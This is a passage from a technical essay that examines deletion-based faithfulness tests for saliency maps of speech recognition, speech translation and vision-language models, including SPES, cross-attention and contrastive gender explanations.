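| Single-cell masking | 71.39 | 8.79 | 9.03 |
| Bubble noise | 65.02 | 10.85 | 13.01 |

SPES wins clearly on all three tasks. To see how close it comes to a perfect score, we need the limits. Fucci and colleagues do not state how they compute the area, but with the trapezoidal rule and 20 steps, a recogniser that failed completely after the first deletion would get

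$$\frac{1}{20}\left(\frac{10.8+100}{2}+19\cdot100\right)\approx97.8.$$

For German translation, BLEU would fall from 30.7 to 0 at the first step, giving an area of $30.7/40\approx0.8$. SPES is therefore about 5 points from the limit for recognition and 1.6 points from it for German. Averaging the 21 points of each curve instead would move the limits to 95.8 for recognition and 1.5 for German. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) reports similar SPES scores on other models and gives 100 as the highest possible value for recognition. But if the curve includes its starting point, a score of 100 would require every transcript to be completely wrong before any deletion.

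The scores for the three tasks are easier to compare if we imagine that all the damage happens at once. A WER curve that stays at 10.8 until a fraction $c$ of the spectrogram is gone, and then jumps to 100, has an area of $100-89.2c$. A BLEU curve that drops from 30.7 to 0 at the same point has an area of $30.7c$. Solving for $c$ gives the following values:

| Method | Recognition | German translation | Spanish translation |
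|---|---|---|---|
| SPES | 8.4% | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| Single-cell masking | 32.1% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| Bubble noise | 39.2% | 35.3% | 37.3% |

On this scale, SPES does about equally well on all three tasks, which is hard to see from 92.54 and 2.34. Every method has slightly lower values for translation, possibly because BLEU falls almost to zero when very few four-word sequences match, even if the model still gets some single words right.

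### Where the lead comes from

Bubble noise is slow, so Fucci and colleagues used only 1,000 masks for it, which took about as long as 20,000 masks for SPES. They also ran SPES with 1,000 masks, once with its usual patches and once with much larger ones (20, 40 and 60 per second).

| Method, with 1,000 masks | Recognition | German translation | Spanish translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPES, usual patches | 75.22 | 6.84 | 7.41 |
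| SPES, large patches | 79.71 | 5.14 | 6.10 |
| Bubble noise | 65.02 | 10.85 | 13.01 |

SPES still does better, but in recognition its lead shrinks from 27.5 points to at most 14.7. Almost half of the original lead therefore came from the larger number of masks. The original comparison is the relevant one for someone with a fixed amount of computing time, since speed is an advantage of SPES. The second comparison is more informative about whether patches work better than bubbles.

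Bubble noise might also have done better with larger bubbles. Fucci and colleagues tried three sizes, and the largest was the best by more than 10 points.

The 21-point lead over single-cell masking in recognition is harder to interpret because the two methods produce maps with different textures. A ten-second recording has 80,000 cells but at most 4,500 patches in any one division, so 20,000 masks give much noisier estimates for cells than for patches. Deletion guided by a noisy map removes scattered cells, which the model can often compensate for using their neighbours. Fucci and colleagues give this robustness as a reason why single-cell masking needs to hide a larger share of the spectrogram. Deleting whole patches would probably do more damage than deleting scattered cells, even if the patches were chosen at random.

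The published results don't include a random order of patches, which would be a useful control here. The closest substitute is a version of SPES that takes its patches from a regular grid, ignoring the outlines of acoustic structures, and it scored 90.73 in recognition. Most of the lead over single-cell masking therefore comes from using patches at all, and less than 2 points from their shape.

Fucci and colleagues also changed other parts of SPES one at a time. Using one division into patches instead of three lowered the recognition score to 92.22, and using the same number of patches for every recording lowered it to 92.37. These differences are tiny, and the scores have no error margins.

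The KL divergence matters much more. Replacing it with the fall in the token's own probability lowered the recognition score to 87.44 and worsened the translation scores to 4.76 for German and 4.99 for Spanish. If the model failed all at once, these scores would correspond to it failing after 14% to 16% of the spectrogram was deleted, roughly twice as much as with the full method.

They had expected the KL divergence to help because the vocabulary has thousands of tokens and beam search doesn't always choose the most probable one. For example, a mask may leave the probability of "grass" at 0.6 but lower that of "glass" from 0.3 to 0.05. The KL divergence reflects this change, which can't be seen from the probability of "grass" alone.

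The logarithm may be just as important. Suppose the model is 99% sure of a token, one mask lowers this to 10%, and another lowers it to 0.1%. The probability falls by similar amounts, 0.89 and 0.989, but the KL divergences are about 2.2 and 6.8 (if we treat all other tokens as one). Testing a version of SPES that used the token's log-probability would show which explanation is right, but Fucci and colleagues didn't do this.

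Standardising the token maps raised the recognition score by 2.6 points on average, but by only 1.25 points, from 94.12 to 95.37, for the setting used afterwards.

This gain may have more to do with WER than with faithfulness. Standardising changes how much weight each token gets in the average but keeps the order of the cells within its map. If one token has much larger scores than the others, nearly all of the top 5% of cells may belong to it. Deleting them might destroy only one word, which adds 5 points of WER in a twenty-word recording. Spreading the same number of deletions across all the words may break most of them. WER counts every word equally, so it favours sentence maps that give the words equal weight.

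Fucci and colleagues also measured how compact the maps are. To compute their *size* score, they scale the saliency values to run from 0 to 1, then average the share of cells above each of a series of thresholds. For recognition, SPES scored 29.71, bubble noise 36.92 and single-cell masking 47.85 (lower is better). But computing this score doesn't involve running the model. Squaring all the values in a map would improve its size score without changing the order of its cells or, therefore, its deletion score. With 1,000 masks and large patches, SPES had a size score of 26.91, better than with its full settings, although its deletion score was almost 13 points worse.

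### Zeros that the model has seen before

The main objection to the deletion score for photographs was that a classifier may fail only because it wasn't trained on images with grey holes. This is less of a problem here because Fucci and colleagues trained their models with SpecAugment, a common technique that sets parts of the training spectrograms to zero to make the model more robust to missing sound. They also normalise each recording, so zero stands for its average energy. Since the models were already trained with this fill value, the researchers don't have to train a new model, as ROAR does, which may rely on different evidence.

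But SpecAugment normally zeroes a few whole bands of frequencies and whole stretches of time, while the deletion test zeroes small irregular patches until nothing is left. Training has therefore prepared the models for cells set to zero, but not for this pattern or for so many of them. The invented passages that made the cap necessary also suggest that the models can't handle heavily damaged input. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, focus on the first 20% of deletions in a related test because they consider the input too degraded after that for meaningful output.

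For SPES, most of the damage happens within the first 20% of deletions. If the error rate never falls along the way and the area follows the trapezoidal rule, a recognition score of 92.54 means that WER had reached at least 73 by the time 20% of the cells were gone. The other two methods' scores depend much more on the later part of the curve, since they are equivalent to sudden failures at between 26% and 39%. A comparison limited to the first 20% would be more reliable, but with steps of 5% it would have only four points after the start.

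### Tuning on the test

Fucci and colleagues chose the settings of SPES by their deletion scores, then used the same metric to compare it with other methods. They tuned it on validation recordings separate from the test set. SPES could still have had an advantage in the comparison, because the chosen settings may improve its deletion scores more than its maps.

Judging by the validation scores, this advantage was probably small compared with the lead. Fucci and colleagues tried 30 combinations of patch number, smoothness and masking rate for SPES, each with and without standardisation. Of the 60 scores, 59 were higher than 79.29, the best score for single-cell masking at any of the masking rates they tried. SPES therefore didn't need its best setting to win, although they had already narrowed the ranges by looking at maps.

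The metric may also favor SPES, because SPES looks for cells whose replacement by zero disturbs the model, and the metric then replaces those cells by zero. FGVis had a similar advantage on photographs. But single-cell masking uses zeros too, so this can't explain why SPES beats it by 21 points.

The choice of fill may explain part of SPES's lead over bubble noise, a method for finding cells where noise disturbs the model. Trinh and Mandel tested bubble noise by adding noise, which matches the method, but Fucci and colleagues tested it with zeros. Running the deletion test with noise as the fill would show how much of SPES's lead depends on using zeros.

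SPES resembles its own test even less than FGVis did, because it doesn't search directly for the most damaging deletions. It averages over masks that each hide about half of the spectrogram, and it keeps the original text fixed. In the deletion test, the top cells are removed together and the model regenerates the whole sentence. A high score therefore shows that the maps predict the effects of a somewhat different kind of damage from the kind used to make them.

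The tuning also shows that a map of the earlier text could be completely wrong without lowering the deletion score much. The deletion test removes only sound, so the text maps can affect the score only through a final step that rescales a token's two maps together. Fucci and colleagues used the metric to decide how often to mask the earlier tokens, and the scores ranged only from 94.42 to 94.50 across every rate from 10% to 90%. They chose 40%, which had the highest score, but the differences are too small to justify choosing one rate over another.

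The deletion score has a similar gap for the sound maps, at the very top of the ranking. In *Echoes of Phonetics*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) used SPES to find which sounds a recogniser relies on, and kept only the top 3% of the cells in each word's map. The first two formants of vowels fell among these cells 65% to 74% of the time on average, compared with about 29% for the fourth formant. For the "sh" sound, the frequency with the most energy was among them about 75% of the time. For "f", which has no clear peak, the figure was 20% for men and 8% for women. The deletion score supports such findings only indirectly, because it tests the averaged map of a whole sentence and its first measurement after the intact recording is taken with 5% of the cells already deleted.

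## Cross-attention against saliency maps: deleting coarser features

SPES maps score well on the deletion metric but take a long time to compute. For a test set with about three hours of English speech, Papi and colleagues needed roughly 27 hours on one graphics processor to compute the maps for their smallest model. Transcribing the same speech took about two and a half minutes. Transcription also produces attention weights, which engineers already use to estimate when a speaker said each word. Papi and colleagues tested whether these weights could also serve as explanations, in part by measuring the deletion score of the regenerated transcript.

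### Attention weights as explanations

Before producing each token, the decoder takes a weighted average of the encoder's audio vectors. Cross-attention sets these weights, so a large weight seems to mark a moment of audio that mattered for the token.

This reading can fail because the encoder mixes information from different moments, so the vector for one moment may contain evidence from a word spoken half a second earlier. An attention weight also measures only how much of a vector enters the average, not how much it affects the output. If two neighbouring vectors are nearly identical, shifting weight from one to the other barely changes the output. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), on models that reason about images, cites evidence that attention weights can change without affecting predictions.

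The smallest model has six decoder layers with eight attention heads each, which gives 48 sets of weights per token. Papi and colleagues first compared these with SPES maps. The correlation ranged from −0.02 to 0.52 for single heads and was 0.577 when the weights were averaged across all 48. In two larger models that handle English and Italian, the correlation for the averaged weights was between 0.485 and 0.633, depending on the language and the task.

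They conclude that cross-attention captures about half of the input's relevance, but this treats a correlation as a share. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one map that a straight-line fit to the other explains, and here it is only 24% to 40%.

The correlation was higher, at 0.752 for the smallest model, when Papi and colleagues compared the attention weights with saliency maps of the encoder's vectors instead of the sound. This fits the idea that mixing in the encoder causes part of the mismatch. But they acknowledge that SPES is itself an imperfect reference, and a correlation can't show which of two maps is wrong because, unlike a deletion test, it doesn't score each map separately.

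### Deleting whole moments of sound

Cross-attention has no frequency axis, and the encoder shortens the recording by a factor of four, so the smallest unit cross-attention can rank is a block of four spectrogram columns, or 40 milliseconds of sound. With 80 frequency bands, each block contains 320 cells.

Papi and colleagues ranked the same blocks with SPES by reducing the 320 saliency values in each block to one number. They then set whole columns to zero, starting with the most salient, and otherwise followed the original SPES test, so a higher score is better.

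They tried three ways of reducing the values, or pooling them, on development recordings:

| Pooling | Deletion score | Correlation with cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the block | 53.03 | 0.459 |
| Maximum over frequency, then average over time | 55.18 | 0.565 |
| Maximum over the block | 57.04 | 0.572 |

The choice between average and maximum pooling can reverse the ranking of two blocks. Suppose that block A has 20 cells with a saliency of 0.9 and 300 with 0.1, while all 320 cells of block B have 0.3. Average pooling ranks B first, at 0.3 against 0.15, but maximum pooling ranks A first, at 0.9 against 0.3.

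Papi and colleagues attribute the result to saliency concentrating in narrow frequency bands, typically below 2,000 Hz, so that averaging over the whole frequency range dilutes it. The maximum did better than the average, which suggests that a few cells in each block carry most of the evidence. If the effects of deleting single cells simply added up, the average would be the better guide to the effect of deleting a whole block.

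The three scores come from the same SPES maps, so the four-point difference comes entirely from how the researchers processed the maps. They used the maximum from then on.

### Cross-attention against the pooled map

On the test recordings, cross-attention had a deletion score of 41.2 and the pooled SPES map had 52.9, so deleting blocks in the SPES order did more damage. The scores can be compared because both methods rank the same blocks for the same model.

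Some of the 11.7-point lead may come from tuning, since the researchers chose the pooling method by its deletion score. But average pooling was only four points worse on the development recordings, so SPES would probably have stayed ahead with any of the three pooling methods. SPES also still has the advantage of using the same zero fill as the test.

Cross-attention may have a further disadvantage when one ranking has to cover the whole sentence. Attention is often concentrated on certain frames, such as the first or last, whatever token the decoder is producing. Papi and colleagues corrected for this in their correlations by standardising the attention scores frame by frame. If this means giving each frame a mean of zero across the tokens, it can't help with a sentence-level ranking, because averaging over the tokens would give every frame a score of zero. With uncorrected weights, the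 test may start by deleting frames that receive a lot of attention but contain little speech.

The pooled map is probably not the best ranking of blocks either. SPES measures the effect of hiding small patches, whereas this test deletes every frequency at once. A map made by masking whole blocks would match the test better. Papi and colleagues did something similar with the encoder's vectors, hiding whole vectors at random and then deleting them in order of saliency. When they varied only the share of vectors hidden at a time, the scores ranged from 44.34 to 61.45, which is a wider range than the gap between cross-attention and SPES.

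Cross-attention did better against other competitors. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, tested it on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and on Canary-Qwen, which connects a speech encoder to a language model. They masked the top-ranked frames and tracked the log-probability of the original tokens, so this is fixed-output scoring. Lower is better here:

| Method | Whisper | Canary-Qwen |
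|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| SHAP | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Masking stretches of time | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Raw attention | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| SaCo | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| LEAF-X | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The last three methods refine attention. LEAF-X, the researchers' own method, gives more weight to heads that focus on a few frames, follows attention through the layers and takes gradients into account. Raw attention scored better than four general-purpose methods but worse than all three refinements. Raw attention's lead over masking stretches of time is too small to be reliable, since the scores varied by an estimated 0.03 to 0.08 between runs.

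The scores need some caution because Ranjan and colleagues treat low values as good, although the published formula measures the *drop* in log-probability, for which high values should be good. Presumably they report what remains after the drop, as the deletion score does. Their results are compatible with those of Papi and colleagues because they didn't test SPES. Cross-attention may be a better guide than LIME but a worse one than SPES.

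### The full map deletes smaller pieces

Without pooling, the SPES map scored 91.3. Papi and colleagues take the gap between this and the other two scores as evidence that cross-attention loses fine detail in time and frequency. It does lose that detail, but the test was also easier for the full map because single cells could be deleted.

Deleting 5% of the frames in a ten-second recording removes half a second of sound, perhaps one or two words, and leaves the rest intact. Deleting 5% of its cells can remove four of the 80 frequency bands from start to finish, which may damage every word. A ranking of cells can also reproduce any ranking of frames by listing all the cells of the top-ranked frame, then all those of the next. The best possible score for cells is therefore at least as high as for frames.

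The full SPES map scores 50.1 points higher than cross-attention. Of that gap, 11.7 points come from ranking the same blocks differently, and the other 38.4 come from using the SPES map to rank cells instead of blocks. Part of the 38.4 reflects real information about which frequencies matter, but part may come from deleting smaller pieces, which would raise even a mediocre map's score. On TED talks, bubble noise scored worst of the three methods that Fucci and colleagues compared, but its 65.02 for ranking cells is well above the pooled SPES map's 52.9. The recordings and models differ, so this only weakly suggests that ranking cells gives higher scores.

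Equal areas of a spectrogram don't necessarily contain equal energy either. In *What Did the MLLM Hear?*, Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) use maps to explain the captions that language models write for recordings of everyday sounds. Their maps have ten frequency bands, a resolution between whole frames and single cells. To test a map, they deleted the region it marked for one sound event, such as a baby's cry. The average deletion covered 26.0% of the spectrogram but removed 37.3% of the energy.

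Over 1,025 events, the log-probability of the words for the targeted event fell by 0.925 on average, while that of the words for other events fell by 0.562. The words for other events are a useful control because both drops are measured on the same damaged recording. The targeted event disappeared from the newly written caption in 59.5% of cases. Deleting a random region with the same area and energy would show how much of these effects depends on the map.

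Cascone and colleagues also found that their maps matched the annotated times of sounds better than maps without frequencies did. They warn that the two versions also differ in how they turn the map into a timeline, so the comparison changes two things at once. The jump from 52.9 to 91.3 has the same problem, because the detail in the ranking and the size of the deleted pieces both change.

### What a random order would add

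Papi and colleagues report no random ranking at either resolution. This makes even the lower scores hard to judge, as we can see from a ranking that ignores the model completely. Suppose we delete the recording from left to right. If speech is spread evenly and each deleted stretch costs the words spoken in it, WER rises in a straight line from 9.5, the model's error rate on intact recordings, to 100. The area is then

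$$\frac{9.5+100}{2}\approx 55.$$

This is slightly higher than the pooled SPES map's score and much higher than cross-attention's. A good ranking of frames should be able to beat it, because breaking a word doesn't normally require deleting all of it. If half of each word were enough, deleting the right halves one word after another would give a score of about 77.

The estimate of 55 is rough, and would be too low if, for example, the model invented text in the blank stretch. The low scores also don't prove that the two rankings misidentify the important blocks. The rankings probably spread their deletions over many words, and a recogniser trained with missing stretches of sound can fill in short gaps, so errors would appear late even if every deleted block was important. A random order of blocks would also spread its deletions, so it would be a fairer comparison than the left-to-right order.

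The matching control for the full map would be to delete patches like those SPES uses in random order. If random patches scored 80, for example, most of the jump from 52.9 to 91.3 could come from the size of the patches. A score of 40 would mean that most of the jump came from the map's information about frequencies.

Researchers working on other kinds of data already run such controls. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) compares its deletion curves with those for a random order and for its own ranking reversed. *What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026), on locating actions in videos, restores deleted time steps once from most to least important and once in the opposite order, then scores the ranking by the signed area between the two curves. A random ranking has an expected score of zero, because its reverse is also random.

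The same subtraction would work for deletion. Random rankings of frames and of cells would then have the same expected score, although the best possible scores could still differ.

### Larger models and Italian

Papi and colleagues also computed deletion scores for full SPES maps on their larger models:

| Model | English recognition | Italian recognition | English to Italian | Italian to English |
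|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (125 million parameters) | 91.3 | – | – | – |
| Small (474 million) | 92.6 | 97.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Large (878 million) | 90.8 | 97.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Higher scores are better for recognition, while lower scores are better for translation. The scores hardly change with model size. We can't tell how much the excellent-looking translation scores could have varied, because they are areas under a BLEU curve and the researchers report the quality of the intact translations in COMET instead of BLEU.

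The 97.0 for Italian is partly due to the small model recognising Italian less accurately. Its WER on intact recordings is 22.3 for Italian and 11.7 for English, so the Italian curve starts higher. If we again assume that the model fails all at once, the higher start explains only about one point of the 4.4-point difference. Under that assumption, the model fails after losing 3.9% of the cells in Italian and 8.4% in English.

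The rest of the difference could mean that the Italian maps are more faithful, but the Italian recogniser may also be easier to disrupt. Italian made up only 16% of the training data, and a model trained on less speech in a language probably loses more accuracy whichever cells are deleted.

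## Gender in speech translation: tracking one word choice

An English speaker who says "I was curious about that, too" gives no grammatical clue to their gender, but an Italian translation needs either "curiosa" (feminine) or "curioso" (masculine). A speech translation model that writes "curiosa" may have relied on the speaker's voice. Conti and colleagues adapted SPES to explain this single word choice, and the deletion metric to test how faithful the explanation is.

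BLEU or word error rate would measure the wrong thing here, because both score the whole sentence. Suppose that deleting the few cells a saliency map ranks highest turns "curiosa" into "curioso" and leaves the rest of a twenty-word translation intact. The map has correctly identified the cells behind the gender choice, but only one word in twenty has changed. A map would score much better if deleting its top-ranked cells garbled the whole sentence.

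Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Gender in Danger?*, had a similar problem when they measured gender bias in translation, because BLEU can change for many reasons unrelated to gender. They built a benchmark, MuST-SHE, from TED talks and paired each reference translation with a "wrong" version that differs only in the gender of the marked words. For a woman who says she was born and brought up in Mumbai, the correct Italian has "nata e cresciuta" and the wrong version has "nato e cresciuto". These pairs gave Conti and colleagues a ready-made alternative for every word they wanted to explain.

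### Target and foil

Contrastive saliency scores each part of the input by how much it made the model choose one output over another. The output the model chose is the *target* and the alternative is the *foil*. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of a language model that continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The word "dog" helps explain why the model didn't choose "crying", and "stop" helps explain why it didn't choose "walking".

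Unlike MuST-SHE, most datasets don't supply foils. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which studies errors by language models, searches the model's ten most probable tokens for a foil that would have led to a better answer. If there is none, it searches the top ten of a stronger model, and if that also fails, a person chooses the foil.

A word may consist of several tokens, so Conti and colleagues first need the probability of a whole word. Multiplying the token probabilities can greatly overestimate the probability of the shorter form when one gendered form is the beginning of the other. In one Italian translation, the model wrote "studentessa" (female student) as "studente" plus "ssa", with a probability of 0.899. The masculine "studente" seemed even more likely, at 0.908, but nearly all of that probability belonged to "studentessa". Once they also required the next token to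 start a new word, the probability of "studente" fell to 0.004. Such cases were rare (fewer than ten), so the correction made little difference to the overall results.

### Two ways to score the contrast

Like SPES, the method zeroes random patches of the spectrogram and averages the effects. Write $p(t)$ and $p(f)$ for the probabilities of the target and the foil with the intact recording, and $\tilde p(t)$ and $\tilde p(f)$ for their probabilities under a mask. The *difference scorer*, which comes from Yin and Neubig, is

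$$S_{\text{diff}}=\left[p(t)-\tilde p(t)\right]-\left[p(f)-\tilde p(f)\right].$$

The *relative scorer* measures how far masking lowers $r$, the target's share of the two probabilities:

$$S_{\text{rel}}=r-\tilde r,\qquad\text{where}\quad r=\frac{p(t)}{p(t)+p(f)}$$

and $\tilde r$ is the same share under the mask.

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced this second formula in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) to measure how much a change to the input affects a text classifier's choice between two classes.

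The two scorers can disagree sharply when the target is much more likely than the foil. In this invented example, mask A hides part of the word "curious", and mask B hides something that distinguishes the speaker's voice:

| | "curiosa" | "curioso" | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact recording | 0.90 | 0.001 | – | – |
| Mask A | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.809 | 0 |
| Mask B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.199 | 0.110 |

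Mask A makes both words ten times less likely, so "curiosa" is still 900 times as likely as "curioso". Mask B reduces that ratio to eight. The relative scorer therefore credits only B, while the difference scorer rates A four times as high as B. The foil's probability is so small that it hardly affects A's difference score, which is almost the same as the fall in the target's probability (0.81).

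The subtraction itself isn't to blame. Yin and Neubig wrote their formula for any model output and mention logits as an example, but Conti and colleagues applied it to probabilities. With log-probabilities, it becomes

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{p(f)}-\ln\frac{\tilde p(t)}{\tilde p(f)},$$

which depends only on the ratio of the two words, as the relative scorer does. It gives 0 for mask A and 4.7 for mask B. A difference scorer of this kind might have done about as well as the relative one.

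Conti and colleagues also cite *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) as having noticed the same limitation. Eberle and colleagues found that contrastive and ordinary maps for sentiment classifiers were nearly identical, with correlations above 0.99. But they used logits, and they suggest a different reason, that evidence for one of two classes is already evidence against the other. That reason doesn't apply to a translation model, which chooses from thousands of tokens.

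The relative scorer has its own weakness, since it can give a high score to a mask that makes both forms unlikely. If a third mask left "curiosa" at 0.002 and "curioso" at 0.001, its relative score would be 0.33, three times that of mask B, although the model would almost certainly write some other word. A test of these maps therefore has to check whether the model still writes either form.

### Coverage and flip rate

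Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2021), in *Let the CAT out of the bag*, make small edits to a text to change a classifier's answer, and use the flip rate to measure how often they succeed. A classifier always picks one of its classes, but a translation model with a damaged recording may write a synonym or something unrelated. Conti and colleagues therefore split the result into two numbers. Suppose they start with $N$ words and, after some deletion, the new translations contain the target in $T$ cases and the foil in $F$ cases. Then

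$$\text{coverage}=\frac{T+F}{N},\qquad\text{flip rate}=\frac{F}{T+F}.$$

Flip rate and coverage can each mislead on their own. For example, two maps, each tested on 100 words, could both have a flip rate of 70%. With the first, 7 words flip gender, 3 stay the same and 90 disappear, so coverage is 10%. With the second, 28 flip, 12 stay the same and 60 disappear, so coverage is 40%. The second map is much better at changing only the gender of the words. But a map could also get high coverage without flipping any words if it ranked silent parts of the recording first, since deleting them would leave every word in place.

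### Results for French

The main experiment used a small translation model with 72 million parameters and only the MuST-SHE words that refer to the speaker. Before any deletion, the model produced one of the two annotated forms for about 54% of these words, and Conti and colleagues kept only those. Among the words they kept, the model produced the correct gender for 77% of the feminine words and 92% of the masculine ones. The target is always the form the model produced, correct or not.

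Deleting 2% of the spectrogram reduced coverage to below 20% with the difference scorer, while coverage with the relative scorer was still above 30% after 20% was deleted. As the invented example would suggest, difference maps correlated much more strongly with ordinary, non-contrastive maps (0.93) than relative maps did (0.33).

Deleting the top 5% of cells in the relative maps flipped more than 70% of the feminine words that remained in coverage. For masculine words, the flip rate levelled off at around 30%. Results for Italian and Spanish were similar. More than 60% of covered feminine words flipped at 5% deletion, and masculine rates were not much above 40%.

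The coverage result is strong evidence against using the difference scorer on probabilities. It is weaker evidence for the relative scorer, because deleting irrelevant cells would also preserve coverage. The flip rates largely rule out that explanation, though Conti and colleagues don't report results for deleting cells in random order. Deleting a random 5% of cells would probably flip far fewer than 70% of the feminine words, but we can't tell how many.

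### Counting only the words that survive

The flip rate ignores every word that has dropped out of coverage, which creates a selection effect. Suppose that after 5% deletion, 28 of 100 feminine words are flipped, 12 are unflipped and 60 have dropped out. After 10%, the counts are 24, 6 and 70. The flip rate has risen from 70% to 80%, even though fewer translations contain the foil. A rising curve can therefore mean that unflipped words are disappearing faster than flipped ones.

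The surviving words may also be unusual. Some probably survive because the surrounding text makes them easy to predict, and the model may assign gender to these words differently than to words it can produce only from clear audio.

Evidence from undamaged recordings is fairly reassuring. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) reports a manual check of the words outside coverage for a model of the same type and two newer ones. These words were typically either gendered synonyms, with about the same accuracy as the covered words, or mistranslations with no gender to assess. But deletion probably produces many more mistranslations, and for those we can't determine whether the gender flipped.

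A simple remedy is to report flipped words as a share of *all* the original words alongside the flip rate. In the example, this share falls from 28% to 24%.

### Why do masculine words flip less?

Conti and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to the masculine. On this account, it writes "curiosa" only when it detects signs of a woman's voice, so deleting those signs will bring back "curioso". The masculine form needs no such evidence, so there is nothing to delete that would change it. The training data make such a default likely, since the talks used for French include 1,569 by men and 725 by women (Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020, *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*). Conti and colleagues describe their explanation as a conjecture that needs testing.

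Two months later, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) published related evidence in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*. They replaced the encoder's output with zeros, so the decoder had to choose between the two forms using only the text already written. The decoder now preferred the masculine form for 119 (78%) of the 152 French words that the full model had made feminine, but the feminine form for only 8 (4%) of the 203 words that the full model had made masculine.

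This supports a masculine default, but it doesn't explain why up to 30% of covered masculine words flipped. If deletion only removed information about the voice, we would expect a figure closer to 4%. Perhaps some deletions make a man's voice look more like a woman's to the model. The most salient frequencies were somewhat lower for masculine words than for feminine ones, so removing the lower part of a man's voice could have this effect.

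The gap between masculine and feminine flip rates was much smaller for three models with a different type of encoder, the Conformer. Both rates were between 30% and 60% after 10% deletion. These models choose the correct form for only 39% to 50% of feminine words, so they seem to use the speaker's voice less.

### Using flips to validate maps

The follow-up used the deletion test to decide which individual maps to trust. For each word, Conti and colleagues deleted between 1% and 20% of the most salient cells and checked whether the gender flipped at any level of deletion. They based their main conclusions on the maps that passed. For French, the gender flipped in 46.8% of all words, with rates of 66.7% for feminine words and 24.9% for masculine words. These percentages count words that dropped out of coverage as failures, so they avoid the selection effect described above. However, testing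 many levels of deletion gives each map several chances to pass.

The sample is small. The follow-up has 355 French words, while the first paper reports 975 for the same model and benchmark, and neither paper explains the difference. The smaller number looks more plausible, because the French part of MuST-SHE had only 2,010 marked words in 2020, many of which referred to people other than the speaker. If the first experiment also had about 355 words, 30% coverage would leave only about 107 for computing flip rates.

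In the maps that passed, the word with the highest saliency was often "I" (36% of the flipped French examples, compared with 28% of all examples). The model seems to link a word such as "curious" back to "I" and use the sound of the speaker's voice there. The higher share among flipped examples supports this, but the difference is modest. Flipped examples are also disproportionately feminine, so they may reflect how the model arrives at feminine forms more than how it chooses gender in general.

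The deletion test gives less support to the second main finding, that the model relies more on formants than on pitch. Average saliency was highest between 350 and 2,500 Hz, the range of the first two formants, rather than between 80 and 350 Hz, the range of the voice's pitch. But in 99.9% of the flipped examples, some of the deleted cells were in the pitch range. The flips therefore can't show which range mattered more, and the conclusion depends on the sizes of the saliency scores, which deletion doesn't test. Deleting the same number of cells from one range at a time would test this more directly.

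These findings may not apply to newer systems. Fucci and colleagues found that SeamlessM4T used the correct form for only 18% of the covered French words about female speakers, and that little information about the speaker's gender reached its translation component. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) asked five speech-to-speech models to state a speaker's gender, and the topic influenced all of their answers. When a man talked about a stereotypically feminine topic or a woman about a stereotypically masculine one, the worst model got the speaker's gender wrong 90% of the time, compared with 2% when voice and topic matched. If a translation model doesn't use the voice to choose gendered forms, deleting vocal cues shouldn't change its choice, so a low flip rate wouldn't mean that its saliency maps are unfaithful.

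## Vision-language models: tracking the probability of a fixed answer

Researchers who test saliency maps for vision-language models usually keep the text fixed, whereas Conti and colleagues let the translation model write a new sentence after each deletion. They feed the vision-language model its original answer, delete pixels, and record how probable that answer remains. The main difficulty is the prefix effect, in which the words already fed back can keep the next word probable even without the picture.

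### One word of a caption

Petsiuk and colleagues used this kind of scoring in 2018 to make maps, though not to test them. To explain a caption, they ran RISE on

$$f(I,s,w_k)=P(w_k\mid I,w_1,\dots,w_{k-1}),$$

the probability of one word $w_k$ given the image $I$ and the beginning of a sentence, $s=(w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})$. A captioning model had described a photograph as "A horse and carriage on a city street". They made one map for "horse" after "A", and another for "carriage" after "A horse and". The sentence doesn't have to come from the model, so they also made a map for "white" as the first word.

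They reported no deletion scores for these maps, and raw scores would have been hard to interpret. "Carriage" is a likely word after "A horse and" even if the picture is blank, so its probability would probably level off at a high value, and the area under its curve would be large for any map. "White" was probably an unlikely first word even with the full picture, so its area would be close to zero for any map.

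### Selecting tokens and rescaling the curve

The method of Xing and colleagues deals with both problems. To limit the prefix effect, they score only the *crucial tokens*, those whose log-probability falls by more than a threshold when the picture is fully blurred. If $K$ is the set of crucial tokens, the score for a partly deleted image $x$ is

$$f(x)=\sum_{t\in K}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

They then rescale this score to be 1 for the original image $I$ and 0 for the fully blurred image $\tilde I$, however likely the answer was at the start.

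The logarithm makes these curves look flatter than probability curves. Suppose a crucial token has a probability of 0.8 with the original image and 0.01 with the blurred one, and deleting part of the image lowers it to 0.1. Almost 90% of the fall in probability has already happened, but the rescaled log-probability is still 0.53. A deletion score of 0.3 or 0.4 on this scale can therefore occur even when the probability falls steeply.

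Xing and colleagues make their maps by searching for a small region whose removal lowers $f$. They compared these maps with those from Grad-CAM; IIA, an extension of Integrated Gradients; and T-MM, which passes relevance back through a transformer's attention layers. The table gives deletion scores (lower is better) for two open models on three sets of questions about images.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5: MMVP | MMStar | CV-Bench | LLaVA-OneVision: MMVP | MMStar | CV-Bench |
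|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.366 | 0.292 | 0.402 | 0.305 | 0.317 | 0.295 |
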